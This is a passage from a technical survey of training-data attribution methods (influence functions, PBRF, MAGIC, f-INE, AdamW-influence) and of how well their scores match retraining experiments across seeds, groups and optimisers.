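Here $H_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\ell_i$ with respect to the outputs. The average of $J_i^\top H_iJ_i$ over the training data is the Gauss–Newton Hessian, $G$. If we also keep only the linear part of $L(z,\theta)$, the objective becomes, up to a constant,

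$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top(G+\lambda I)\Delta+\varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta_s)^\top\Delta$$

Setting its slope to zero gives

$$\Delta=-\varepsilon\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta_s)$$

This is the classical formula with the damped Gauss–Newton Hessian in place of the ordinary one. The derivation doesn't require a finished training run or a loss that is convex in the parameters, so it suits neural networks. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted the PBRF as the target for language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents it as a standard reformulation.

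### How well the scores match each target

Bae and colleagues compared influence scores with all three kinds of retraining on a tenth of MNIST. The Spearman correlations were as follows:

| Network | Cold-start retraining | Warm-start retraining | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
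| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

These figures are rough because they rest on 20 deletions per network, and LeNet's 0.52 is compatible with anything from about 0.1 to 0.8. Still, the scores predict the PBRF well in most of the networks, and there is no sign that they predict cold-start retraining in any of them.

The PBRF could be criticized as an artificial target, built so that the formula would match it. A further experiment by Bae and colleagues partly addresses this criticism because it uses ordinary training. They continued training twice, once with all the data and once without the chosen example, and applied the difference between the resulting parameters to the original model. This removes the effect of training for longer. Across four datasets, the Spearman correlations with influence scores were between 0.52 and 0.75, compared with −0.14 to 0.57 for plain warm-start retraining,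 so unfinished training explains some of the poor results. But both continuations start from a model that has already learned from the example, so the experiment provides no evidence about the warm-start gap.

### Why a good local estimate can fail

The PBRF differs most from retraining for examples that the model has already fitted. When $\varepsilon=-1/n$, the two terms for the deleted example nearly cancel, leaving a constant push on the model's output for that example, as strong as the current slope of its loss. If the model fits the example perfectly, that slope is zero, so there is no push.

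In the model with parameters $a$ and $b$, deleting the second example therefore doesn't change the PBRF, so that example's influence score of zero is exactly right for the PBRF. Yet retraining from zero without the example raises the loss on it from 0 to 2 (using half the squared error). A training set of two examples is an extreme case, but Zhang and Zhang's analysis found that influence scores similarly underestimate the effect of retraining in very wide networks that fit their training data closely.

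Sceptics have argued more generally that learning an example and then moving away from it isn't the same as never having seen it. They also noted that there was little outside evidence that influence scores revealed anything about how a network depends on its data, and suggested using the scores only to form hypotheses. One of the few successes was finding mislabelled examples. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to a tenth of their MNIST images. Checking the 20% of images with the largest PBRF effect on their own loss found over 80% of the mislabelled ones, and influence scores performed similarly. This is useful, but it doesn't require accurately predicting what retraining would do.

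Later evidence was somewhat more encouraging. Anthropic's influence scores suggested that training a language model on "A is B" does little to teach it "B is A", and separate experiments confirmed this. Influence functions with a good approximation of the Gauss–Newton Hessian also seem to partly predict how models behave after training on random halves of the data.

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, measured how long the predictions stay accurate as training continues. They took a saved model, slightly reduced the weight of one training example, and continued training alongside an unchanged copy that saw the same batches in the same order. They did this for 32 training examples and compared the resulting changes in loss on 16 test examples with the influence scores. For BERT, trained to classify the sentiment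 of sentences, the Pearson correlation was high after a few steps but soon fell to around zero. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation started lower and declined steadily.

Schioppa and colleagues explain that a small difference in the parameters changes every later gradient, so the difference compounds. They proved an upper bound on the distance between the two runs. This bound grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates, and the distances they measured also grew exponentially. Influence functions are based on the assumption that this distance stays proportional to the change in the training example's weight. They conclude that influence functions can predict only a limited number of further training steps, and that retraining from scratch is the wrong test for them.

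This supports the claim that earlier tests compared the wrong things, but it helps little if someone wants to know how a model would have turned out without certain data. The decline to zero may overstate the problem, because each measured change came from a single pair of runs, and differences that compound in this way behave much like random noise. The average change over many runs could still correlate with the scores after the changes in individual runs no longer do.

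### When individual scores don't add up

Most practical decisions are about groups of examples, such as all those from one source. Bae and colleagues found that as they removed a larger share of the data, the linearisation error rose sharply and the warm-start gap also grew.

The sum of influence scores can differ from the result of retraining partly because the scores use the original Hessian, even though deleting data changes the curvature of the loss. For example, a model trained on 1, 2, 3 and 6 has its minimum at 3. The formula predicts no change from deleting the 3 and a change of −0.75 from deleting the 6, for a total of −0.75. The true change from deleting both is −1.5, because the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5. Deleting half the data halves the curvature, so the minimum moves twice as far as the formula predicts.

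A *Newton step* recalculates the Hessian without the group, which gives exactly −1.5 here. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) explains that this correction matters most when a model has at least about as many parameters as training examples. But a Newton step requires inverting a new Hessian for every group. The paper's faster alternative divides each score by $1-h_i$, where $h_i$ reflects how much of the curvature comes from the example itself. In our model $h_i$ is a quarter, so the predicted total for the pair becomes −1. This rescaling is exact for deleting the 6 alone, but its prediction for the pair is still too small.

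How much this matters depends on the group. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, removed random groups and used the PBRF as the reference. The summed scores ranked the groups accurately but estimated the sizes of their effects less accurately. For a logistic regression that distinguished dogs from fish, with 30% of the data removed, the median $R^2$ (which also penalises errors of size) was 0.891. Splitting each group into two clusters and reweighting them raised it to 0.945. The error tended to be larger when the individual scores within a group varied more. Those scores can be large even when their total is near zero, because positive and negative scores cancel.

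The effect of removing a group of similar examples is harder to predict. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) built most of their groups from a random training example and the 399 others on which the model's outputs were most similar. They then retrained from scratch without each group and measured the change in average test loss. The Spearman correlation between this change and the group's summed influence scores was strong on MNIST but close to zero in the harder of their six settings.

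Their remedy is to include the curvature of the loss they want to predict. Let $u_S$ be the sum of $H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta)$ over the group, and let $g$ and $H_f$ be the gradient and Hessian of the test loss. The predicted effect of removing the group is

$$\frac{1}{n}\,g^\top u_S+\frac{1}{2n^2}\,u_S^\top H_f\,u_S$$

The first term is the usual sum of individual scores, and the second contains a contribution from every pair of examples. For a group of $m$ near-copies, the first term grows in proportion to $m$ and the second in proportion to $m^2$. Adding up individual scores therefore tends to underestimate the harm from removing a group of similar, helpful examples and to overestimate the benefit from adding such a group.

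The second term raised the correlation by as much as 0.67. Since Heo and colleagues used the same individual scores and retrained models in both comparisons, much of the failure must have come from adding the scores up. The gain may be smaller for a single query than for the average test loss. The average has a small gradient near a good solution, so the second term accounts for more of the change in loss.

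The same problem can make data selection worse. Heo and colleagues chose 13,534 examples from a pool of about 270,000 to fine-tune the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Choosing the examples with the highest individual scores gave an average of 57.3 across seven tasks, compared with 63.0 for choosing at random. About two thirds of that gap came from one test of school mathematics. Allowing for overlap between examples raised the average to 66.9. In a smaller experiment on MNIST, the images with the highest individual scores showed only a few of the ten digits.

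## Repeating the training run

Training a neural network twice with the same data and code usually produces two different models, because a new random seed changes the initial parameters and the order of the data, and training can then reach a different minimum. The effect of deleting a training example can therefore change from run to run. Suppose deleting an image raises the loss on a query by 0.04 on average, but the loss also varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2. The difference in loss between one model trained with the image and one trained without it then has a standard deviation of about 0.28, seven times the average effect. Estimating the effect with a standard error of 0.02 would take 200 runs with the image and 200 without it.

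Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured this noise on datasets small enough to test every pair of training and test images. They used 150 MNIST images from three classes and 500 CIFAR-10 images, and trained small convolutional networks ten times with and without each training image. For each pair, they used a t-test to compare the average effect of deleting the training image with the variation between models. When the initial parameters varied, the average p-value was 0.331 on MNIST and 0.692 on CIFAR-10, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. When only the order of the data varied, the averages were 0.025 and 0.487, respectively.

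The starting parameters seem to add more noise than the order of the data, and the noise often hides the effect of a single training image. Nguyen and colleagues found a few pairs of training and test images with a consistent effect, and they advise relying on influence scores only for those. That advice is hard to follow, because finding such pairs takes the repeated training that the scores are meant to avoid.

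### Influence as a change in a distribution

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that the definition of influence should account for the randomness of training. They treat a training run as a draw from a probability distribution over models, where the dataset determines the distribution and the seed determines which model is drawn. They define an example's influence as how much the distribution changes when that example is deleted from the dataset.

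There are several ways to measure the change. Let $X$ be the model's output on a query after training on all the data, and $Y$ its output after training without the example. *Mean influence* is $\mathbb{E}(X)-\mathbb{E}(Y)$, the difference in average output. *Variance influence* is $\mathrm{Var}(Y)-\mathrm{Var}(X)$, which is positive if outputs vary more across runs without the example. *Wasserstein influence* is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of $X$ and $Y$, so it responds to changes in both average and spread.

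These measures can pick out different examples. In a small regression problem, deleting one data point moved the average prediction the most, while deleting another moved it only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also ranked 20 random deletions, each of 10% of the data, for two small networks. The top two by mean influence and the top two by variance influence overlapped by 8% for one network and 11% for the other, compared with 10% expected by chance. Some of the difference between the rankings may be noise, because they estimated each distribution from only 50 runs. The usual LDS tests only mean influence, so they recommend a version based on the Wasserstein distance.

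They also argue that noise can explain the poor results of leave-one-out tests. They trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the strength of concrete, and used unrolling to predict how its output would change after removing each training example. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero for single runs, but approached 0.9 when they averaged over hundreds of seeds. They chose the seeds for the full and retrained models independently, so the result doesn't depend on the two models following the same training path.

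This is good evidence that a single example can have a predictable average effect even when it isn't visible in individual runs. It also supports the suspicion that noise caused some of the low correlations on ImageNet. But the network was small, and unrolling is usually more accurate than the influence function. We still don't know how much the correlations for ResNet50 would improve with hundreds of seeds.

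Their theory does connect the two methods. Let $r_t$ be the change in the parameters at step $t$ caused by leaving out example $z$, to first order. Averaged over the random choice of batches (the examples used in each step), it follows

$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta_t H_t)\,r_t+\frac{\eta_t}{n}\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $H_t$ is the Hessian. Once the parameters have settled, $r$ stops changing when $Hr=\frac{1}{n}\nabla L(z,\theta)$, so

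$$r=\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

This is the influence function's prediction for deleting $z$. The prediction applies at whichever minimum a run reaches, so the loss doesn't need to be convex. One can train many models on all the data, shift each by its own $r$, and treat the results as an approximate sample of models trained without $z$.

The proof requires a falling learning rate and a run that ends at a minimum. It doesn't determine how far the parameters move in directions where the loss is flat, which depends on the history of the run, though this made little difference in the concrete experiment. More seriously, the formula still can't account for retraining that reaches a different minimum. In the tests on changes in variance, every method except unrolling did poorly.

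### One run or the average run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, separate the error of an attribution method into two parts. Let $f$ be the output of a newly trained model and $\hat f$ the prediction. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(f)$$

A better method can reduce the first term but not the second, which comes from the randomness of training. The scores are random too, as *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out, which lowers an uncorrected LDS further.

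Ilyas and Engstrom remove the second term by keeping the same initial parameters and data order and predicting what that particular run would have produced without certain examples. Their method, MAGIC, is an exact form of unrolling that calculates the derivative through every training step. For a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, they removed random sets of 1% of the images and repeated the run. MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, it had an LDS of 0.97. The comparison with existing methods favours MAGIC, because methods such as TRAK estimate the effect on an average run rather than on one particular run.

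Explaining a deployed model's error requires information about the run that produced that model, but choosing data for a future model requires the average effect across seeds, because the next run will have a different seed. Averaging MAGIC's scores over many seeds would also give that average, but it would take many training runs.

### Influence as a hypothesis test

Even an accurate average over training runs can hide differences that affect which example to remove. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, describe two harmful training examples. Removing the first raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points in every run, while removing the second raises it by 1 point in only one run out of ten, so the average effect is the same. Someone who plans to train one model should probably remove the first, but someone who will train many models and keep the best should remove the second.

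Panda and colleagues define influence by how easily one could tell from a trained model whether an example was in its training data. Imagine a rule that flags models as having been trained without the example. Let $\alpha$ be the share of models trained with the example that the rule flags by mistake, and $\beta$ the share of models trained without it that the rule misses. The influence is

$$\mu=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

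where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the results with and without the example follow two normal curves of equal width, $\mu$ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. A rule that wrongly flags 5% and misses 50% gives $\mu=1.64$. One that wrongly flags 5% and misses 95% is no better than guessing and gives $\mu=0$.

Measuring $\mu$ directly would take hundreds of training runs with and without the example. The f-INE algorithm instead collects gradient similarities throughout a single run, from random batches that include the example and from others that don't. It subtracts a second model's corresponding values to remove shared trends. This saves much computation, but the spread it measures comes mostly from differences between steps of one run, not between separate runs as the definition requires.

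The f-INE paper tested stability by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B with three seeds on data that included 50 planted examples biased against Joe Biden. Over 60% of the planted examples were in the top 20% of f-INE's scores, compared with 44% for LESS, a gradient-similarity method for language models. Relative to their average size, f-INE's scores varied 64% less between seeds than LESS's.

Finding more of the planted examples is a real improvement, but the stability figure is less convincing because f-INE tries many rules and keeps the value of $\mu$ furthest from zero. This makes the average score larger, so the relative variation can fall even if the ranking of examples is no steadier. Panda and colleagues also didn't retrain Llama without the top-ranked examples to see whether its behaviour changed.

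### What 1,000 models can measure

Researchers can measure influence by brute force if the dataset is small. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the language model GPT-Neo 1.3B 1,000 times, each time on a random half of 1,500 questions and answers. They calculated one record's influence on another as the average loss on the second record across models trained without the first, minus the average across models trained with it. The paper studies how influence is distributed across training records, not across random seeds, but each influence value compares averages over about 500 models trained with the record and 500 trained without it.

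The dataset contained 1,000 unique records and 100 groups of five near-copies, which differed by one token (a word or part of a word). Training on a unique record lowered the loss on that record by 1.41 on average, compared with only 0.50 for a record with near-copies. The models had learned the near-copied records at least as well, since their answers matched those records much more closely than the unique ones. But a random half of the data leaves out all four of a record's near-copies only one time in 16, so a model trained without the record had nearly always trained on something almost identical.

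Meeus and colleagues also checked how many models they needed. They split the 1,000 models into groups, ranked the records in each group by their effect on themselves, and compared the rankings. The rankings agreed better as the groups grew, and the variation in the effects became negligible at 500 models. Records' effects on themselves are usually the largest in the dataset, so ranking their smaller effects on one another could take more models.

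Scores for single examples might also differ between runs because of near-copies. If several examples can teach a model the same thing, small details of the run may determine which of them affects the model, though the group as a whole could still matter every time.

### An arithmetic experiment

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested both single pieces of text and whole kinds of data. They trained language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch, on half web text and half arithmetic. The arithmetic came in equal amounts of four kinds:

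- **Worked examples** set out a calculation step by step, such as 17 × 2 = 34, then 34 + 6 = 40.
- **Primitive facts** gave separate calculations, such as 88 × 2 = 176 and 412 + 6 = 418, without using one result in the next.
- **Verbal procedures** described the steps in sentences.
- **Code traces** wrote the steps as lines of a program.

The training data never included a calculation that added first and then multiplied. The test was 200 problems of that type, in the same format as the worked examples. The 152-million-parameter model solved all 200 after a third of its training. An 86-million-parameter model solved 189 by the end of its training, and models trained on web text alone solved none.

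Lee and colleagues used MAGIC to score each block of 512 tokens for its effect on the loss on test problems. They first tried to score a full 30,518-step run of the smaller model. MAGIC works backwards through training, and the gradient it carries grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each step. That growth compounds to a factor of at least $10^{52}$ over the full run, but the largest ordinary 32-bit floating-point number is about $3\times10^{38}$, so 44.7% of the scores were not finite.

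Limiting the size of this gradient made every score finite but didn't make the scores accurate. The LDS was 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. Each figure came from only 12 retrained models, so neither differs significantly from zero, but a moderate correlation is still possible. The limit also meant the scores were no longer exact derivatives.

### Accurate scores over 100 steps

Lee and colleagues had much more success with short windows, each of which started from a saved checkpoint and ran for 100 steps on new data. They scored the blocks in those steps, removed a random 1% of the blocks, and repeated the 100 steps from the same checkpoint in the same order. They did this 48 times for each of four windows in the larger model's training.

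| Test problems solved at the start | Median LDS | Range over eight queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0.99 | 0.98–1.00 |
| 17 of 200 | 0.86 | 0.78–0.96 |
| 89 of 200 | 0.99 | 0.98–1.00 |
| 174 of 200 | 0.99 | 0.99–0.99 |

Scores based on gradient similarity at one checkpoint did far worse, with LDS values of 0.21 and 0.13 in two of the larger model's windows. They still looked sensible because they tended to rank arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful.

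In the smaller model, the scores were less accurate for longer windows. With 256 blocks per step, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for windows of 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 steps and −0.08 for 400 steps. This fits Schioppa and colleagues' finding that small differences between two runs compound as training continues.

Batch size also seemed to matter. The LDS was at least 0.97 with 512 blocks per step but only 0.08 with 64. However, smaller batches need more steps to get through the same data. The 512-block windows lasted 25 steps but would have taken 200 with 64 blocks per step. Lee and colleagues don't name either batch size or the number of steps as the main cause, and they didn't run the smaller model with 512 blocks for 100 steps, which would have helped to separate the two.

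The number of steps seems the more likely explanation. Longer windows did worse even at a fixed batch size, and a 100-step window with 128 blocks per step had an LDS of 0.85, better than one 256-block window of the same length. The larger model's windows also worked with 512 blocks and 100 steps, although results from a different model can't settle the question.

### Rankings that don't carry over

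The scores' rankings of which blocks matter for learning arithmetic were almost unrelated between runs, despite an LDS of 0.99. The Spearman correlation between block scores was 0.00 to 0.08 for different seeds of the smaller model, and −0.01 to 0.09 for four windows that had identical blocks and differed only in batch size, optimiser or a constant in the optimiser. The top 5% of blocks in two runs overlapped about as much as they would by chance.

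Errors in the scores can't easily explain this. MAGIC used each run's own optimiser, which avoids the error of assuming the wrong one, and the LDS was 0.84 even for a window trained with the newer optimiser Muon. The method therefore worked well in that setting, even though the scores did not transfer well to it. A block's effect seems to depend on details such as what the model has already learned when it trains on the block.

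Even within one run, the rankings of blocks for different test sums agreed only weakly, with correlations of 0.08 to 0.42, so a block that helped with one sum often did little for another.

Averaging over runs might recover a steadier ranking. Suppose a block's score is the sum of a part that is the same in every run and an unrelated part that is new each time. If the correlation between two runs is $\rho$, the correlation between two separate averages over $k$ runs is

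$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

At $\rho=0.08$, the highest correlation between seeds, one would need to average 46 runs to reach a correlation of 0.8. At $\rho=0.04$, one would need 96. If the true correlation is zero, averaging would not help.

A new seed can change which attribution method appears to work, so testing on only one seed could lead someone to pick the wrong method. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) examined reinforcement learning in which a language model learns from its own answers. Across three runs with identical settings, the size of the gradients identified relevant answers better than chance in the first run, their direction did so in the second, and both did in the third. Drawing new answers from the second run's saved model brought the result for direction back to about chance.

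### Kinds of data that matter in every run

Although the rankings of blocks changed, the kinds of data near the top and bottom stayed much the same. Lee and colleagues looked at the most helpful 5% of blocks and the most harmful 5%. When the larger model was starting to solve the test problems, worked examples made up an eighth of all blocks but a third of the most helpful ones and almost as much of the most harmful. Primitive facts showed the same pattern, while web text was rare in both groups. Similar patterns appeared in the smaller model and with other seeds, batch sizes and optimisers.

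This is possible because each kind of arithmetic filled 3,200 blocks in a window. Averaging over that many blocks removes most of the part of a block's score that changes from run to run and leaves what the blocks have in common. The pattern did change in fully trained versions of the smaller model, where web text became more common among the most helpful blocks and worked examples became less common. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the model having already seen all the arithmetic blocks, while the web text was new.

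If one kind of block has a large share of the extreme scores, the test loss is sensitive to individual blocks of that kind, but the kind isn't necessarily helpful overall. For example, four blocks with effects of +5, −5, +4 and −4 would dominate both ends of the ranking but add up to zero, while four blocks with effects of +1 each would appear at neither end but add up to 4. In the experiment, the average score for each kind was small and changed sign between windows.

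Lee and colleagues measured the overall benefit of each kind by deleting it completely. They started from the checkpoint that solved 17 problems, removed 3,200 of 25,600 blocks, and trained on the rest for eight passes. They repeated each deletion with three seeds and compared it with removing 3,200 random blocks. In the table, a frequency of 1 means a kind was as common among the extreme scores as in all the data.

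| Data removed | Frequency in most helpful 5% | Frequency in most harmful 5% | Average problems solved after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 2.43 | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 2.14 | 2.16 | 126 |
| Code traces | 1.39 | 1.41 | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 1.21 | 1.23 | 144 |
| Web text | 0.16 | 0.19 | 163 |
| Random blocks | – | – | 148 |

Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 problems with any seed, compared with 148 after random removal. Adding up the scores of the worked examples would have predicted almost no effect. As with other groups of similar examples, the individual scores don't add up to the effect of removing the whole group. The model also trained for much longer than 100 steps after the removal.

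The result for worked examples partly reflects their format. They were the only training data in the same format as the test, and these models could score 99% on sums in one format and almost nothing on the same sums in another. Without worked examples, a model might still learn the arithmetic but fail to set out its answer correctly. The result for primitive facts is better evidence that arithmetic itself helps, because those facts shared neither the test's format nor its two-step structure. Removing them led to 22 fewer solved problems than random removal did, though some of that loss may come from having less arithmetic overall. Similarly, the gain from removing web text may come from the larger share of arithmetic, which rose from 50% to 57%, so it doesn't show that web text was harmful.

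The more common a kind of arithmetic was among the extreme scores, the more removing it hurt performance, and this held across all four kinds. Sensitivity might therefore help identify which kinds of data are worth testing by deletion. But the two rankings would match by chance one time in 24, and the losses from removing code traces and verbal procedures weren't statistically significant.

The deletion results were similar in the smaller model. Lee and colleagues also repeated the deletions on two models that had trained on either web text or code before learning arithmetic. Removing worked examples again left both models unable to solve any problems, and removing primitive facts caused the next largest drop in performance.

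### Why scores for tabular models were more stable

Rankings of single examples don't always change so much. In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) studied a small model that makes predictions from tables of data. They trained it on 5,000 small synthetic classification tasks and scored each task for its effect on performance across 22 real datasets. They then calculated the average Spearman correlation between scores from different seeds and checkpoints, first for single tasks and then after combining the scores by how the tasks had been generated, for example with missing values or misleading shortcuts.

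| Attribution method | Agreement on single tasks | Agreement on kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Scores for kinds of task were again more stable than scores for single examples, but only slightly. The results differed from the arithmetic experiment mainly in the single examples, where correlations were around 0.8 instead of below 0.1.

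Several differences in design could explain this. The tabular model trained on 120,000 tasks in total, so each of the 5,000 distinct tasks appeared about 24 times, whereas each block in the arithmetic windows appeared only twice. The timing of any one appearance therefore mattered less for the tabular model. The tabular query was also an average over 22 datasets, which smooths out effects specific to one of them, whereas Lee and colleagues used individual sums. Classification tasks also probably differ from each other more than blocks of sums do, so more of a task's effect may be the same in every run.

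The comparison was also easier because Bouadi and colleagues included different checkpoints as well as seeds, and two checkpoints from the same run share most of their training history. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) also reports highly consistent rankings across random seeds, but changing the seed is a weaker test if it affects only the scoring and not the training.

The choice of attribution method may matter too. MAGIC follows the exact path of one run, so its scores include effects specific to that run. Influence functions and TRAK use gradients from trained models and largely ignore the order of the data. A task that produces large gradients in every model can get an extreme score from these methods every time, even if removing it would have different effects in different runs. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell which matters most.

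Retraining gave some support to the influence function's stable scores. Bouadi and colleagues removed the 5% of tasks that the influence function ranked highest and retrained the model from scratch. Its average ROC-AUC, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell by 0.013, compared with 0.002 after random removal. However, a ranking can be consistent across runs and still be wrong. Representation similarity also gave fairly stable scores, with a correlation of 0.70, but removing its top 10% of tasks slightly improved the model.

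## A different optimiser or learning rate

An unrolling method follows an example's effect from one training step to the next, so its formula has to match the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. Hara and colleagues derived their formula for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the parameters against the average gradient of each batch. Most large language models are trained with AdamW, whose steps also depend on earlier gradients. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026), Deng, Hu and colleagues tested the SGD formula on models trained with AdamW, derived a corrected version, and studied the remaining errors.

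### The effect of one update

Their target is narrower than leave-one-out retraining. It is the change in the final model's loss on a query when a recorded run of $T$ steps is repeated from the same initial parameters with the same batches, except that the update at step $s$ ignores one example, $z$. As in the tests of MAGIC, both runs share a seed.

The formula for SGD, called *SGD-influence*, estimates this change as

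$$L(q,\theta'_T)-L(q,\theta_T)\approx\frac{\eta_s}{b}\,\nabla L(q,\theta_T)^\top(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\,\nabla L(z,\theta_s)$$

where $b$ is the batch size, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$, and $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. It is easiest to read from right to left. Ignoring $z$ at step $s$ displaces the parameters by $\eta_s/b$ times its gradient. Displaced parameters have slightly different gradients at the next step, so each later step multiplies the displacement by $I-\eta_tH_t$. This shrinks it in directions where the loss curves gently upwards and enlarges it where the loss curves downwards. The query's gradient then converts the final displacement into a change in loss. As before, a positive score means that $z$ was helping.

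Hara and colleagues tested the formula on very small networks trained with SGD on 200 examples. Its scores had a Kendall's tau (another rank correlation) of 0.45 to 0.75 with the true effects on three datasets, compared with 0.27 to 0.54 for the influence function. Deng and colleagues used a version from *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) that needs less computation. This version approximates each Hessian from the gradients of the examples in the batch and scores every training example in one backward pass through the recorded run.

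### What AdamW does differently

AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter, $m$ for its gradient and $v$ for the square of its gradient. Leaving out a correction that matters mainly early in training, its update is

$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2$$

$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta_t\lambda)\theta_t-\eta_t\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Here $g_t$ is the batch's gradient, $\lambda$ sets the weight decay, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

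Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ can change which of two examples has more influence. Suppose gradients are usually about 1 for one parameter and 0.01 for another. Example A has the gradient (2, 0), example B has (0, 0.1), and the query has (1, 1). If we ignore curvature, the SGD formula gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 0.1, up to a common factor. AdamW divides each gradient by its usual size, so the scores become 2 and 10, and B has more influence than A.

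The average $m$, known as momentum, spreads an example's effect over time. With $\beta_1=0.9$, a gradient has 10% of its effect in its own step, 9% in the next and 8.1% in the one after, reaching a total of about 65% after ten steps. SGD-influence counts the whole effect in the first step, so it overstates the effect of examples from the last few steps compared with earlier ones.

The average $v$ also depends on the example $z$. If $z$ made the batch's gradient larger, leaving it out lowers $v$, which makes the following steps larger even though they don't use $z$.

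*Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* (Liu and Li, 2026) measured these delays by disturbing one part of the optimiser at a time. In simulated problems with 512 parameters, a disturbance in the parameters had its largest effect after about 6 steps, one in $m$ after about 16, and one in $v$ after about 26. The paper also changed the gradient of a single batch while training networks on CIFAR-10, and ranked such changes by their largest effect on the loss over the next 12 steps. The effect after one step correlated with this ranking at 0.545 (Spearman) for a convolutional network and 0.566 for a fully connected one. Following the disturbance through the parameters, $m$ and $v$ raised the correlations to 0.888 and 0.762.

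Deng and colleagues' corrected formula, *AdamW-influence*, does the same for single examples. It removes the example's gradient from the batch, then tracks how this changes the parameters, $m$, and $v$ together. This takes about three times as much computation and working memory as SGD-influence.

### Accuracy with each formula

Deng and colleagues compared both formulas with actual repeated runs in four settings:

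- A fully connected network (MLP) with two hidden layers of 16 units, trained for one epoch on 4,992 MNIST images.
- A small convolutional network (CNN), trained on the same number of images for one epoch.
- GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, trained further for three epochs on 512 blocks of Wikipedia text.
- Llama 3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, fine-tuned for one epoch on 512 instructions with answers.

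The experiments covered 200 training examples for each image classifier and 50 for each language model. The table gives the Spearman correlation between predicted and measured effects, averaged over queries.

| Model | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | $10^{-3}$ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| MLP | $10^{-4}$ | 0.294 | 0.242 |
| MLP | $10^{-5}$ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| CNN | $10^{-3}$ | 0.090 | 0.015 |
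| CNN | $10^{-4}$ | 0.511 | 0.122 |
| CNN | $10^{-5}$ | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2 | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 0.825 | 0.432 |
| GPT-2 | $10^{-5}$ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | $2\times10^{-6}$ | 0.342 | 0.197 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

The corrected formula did better in every row, but it could still be inaccurate. Its largest relative gain, for the CNN at $10^{-3}$, was sixfold but only raised the correlation from 0.015 to 0.090. The learning rate often mattered more than the choice of formula. For the MLP, the uncorrected formula at $10^{-5}$ did far better than the corrected one at $10^{-3}$.

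The good results for the image classifiers are also less useful than they look, because those networks had probably learned very little. AdamW moves a parameter by at most about the learning rate in each step, so no parameter could move by much more than 0.0008 in this run of 78 steps at $10^{-5}$. A rate of $10^{-3}$ is more typical for such networks, and Deng and colleagues used it when they later selected MNIST images. The GPT-2 results are more encouraging, because people do fine-tune language models at those rates. The stated warm-up for Llama raises the learning rate from near zero over 100 steps, but 512 examples in batches of 8 make only 64 steps, so the actual rates were presumably lower than those in the table.

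When Deng and colleagues trained the image classifiers with SGD instead, the ranking of the formulas reversed. At a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, SGD-influence had correlations of 0.707 for the MLP and 0.808 for the CNN, while AdamW-influence had 0.047 and 0.036. This is good evidence that a formula does better because it matches the optimiser, and that AdamW-influence isn't simply a better method.

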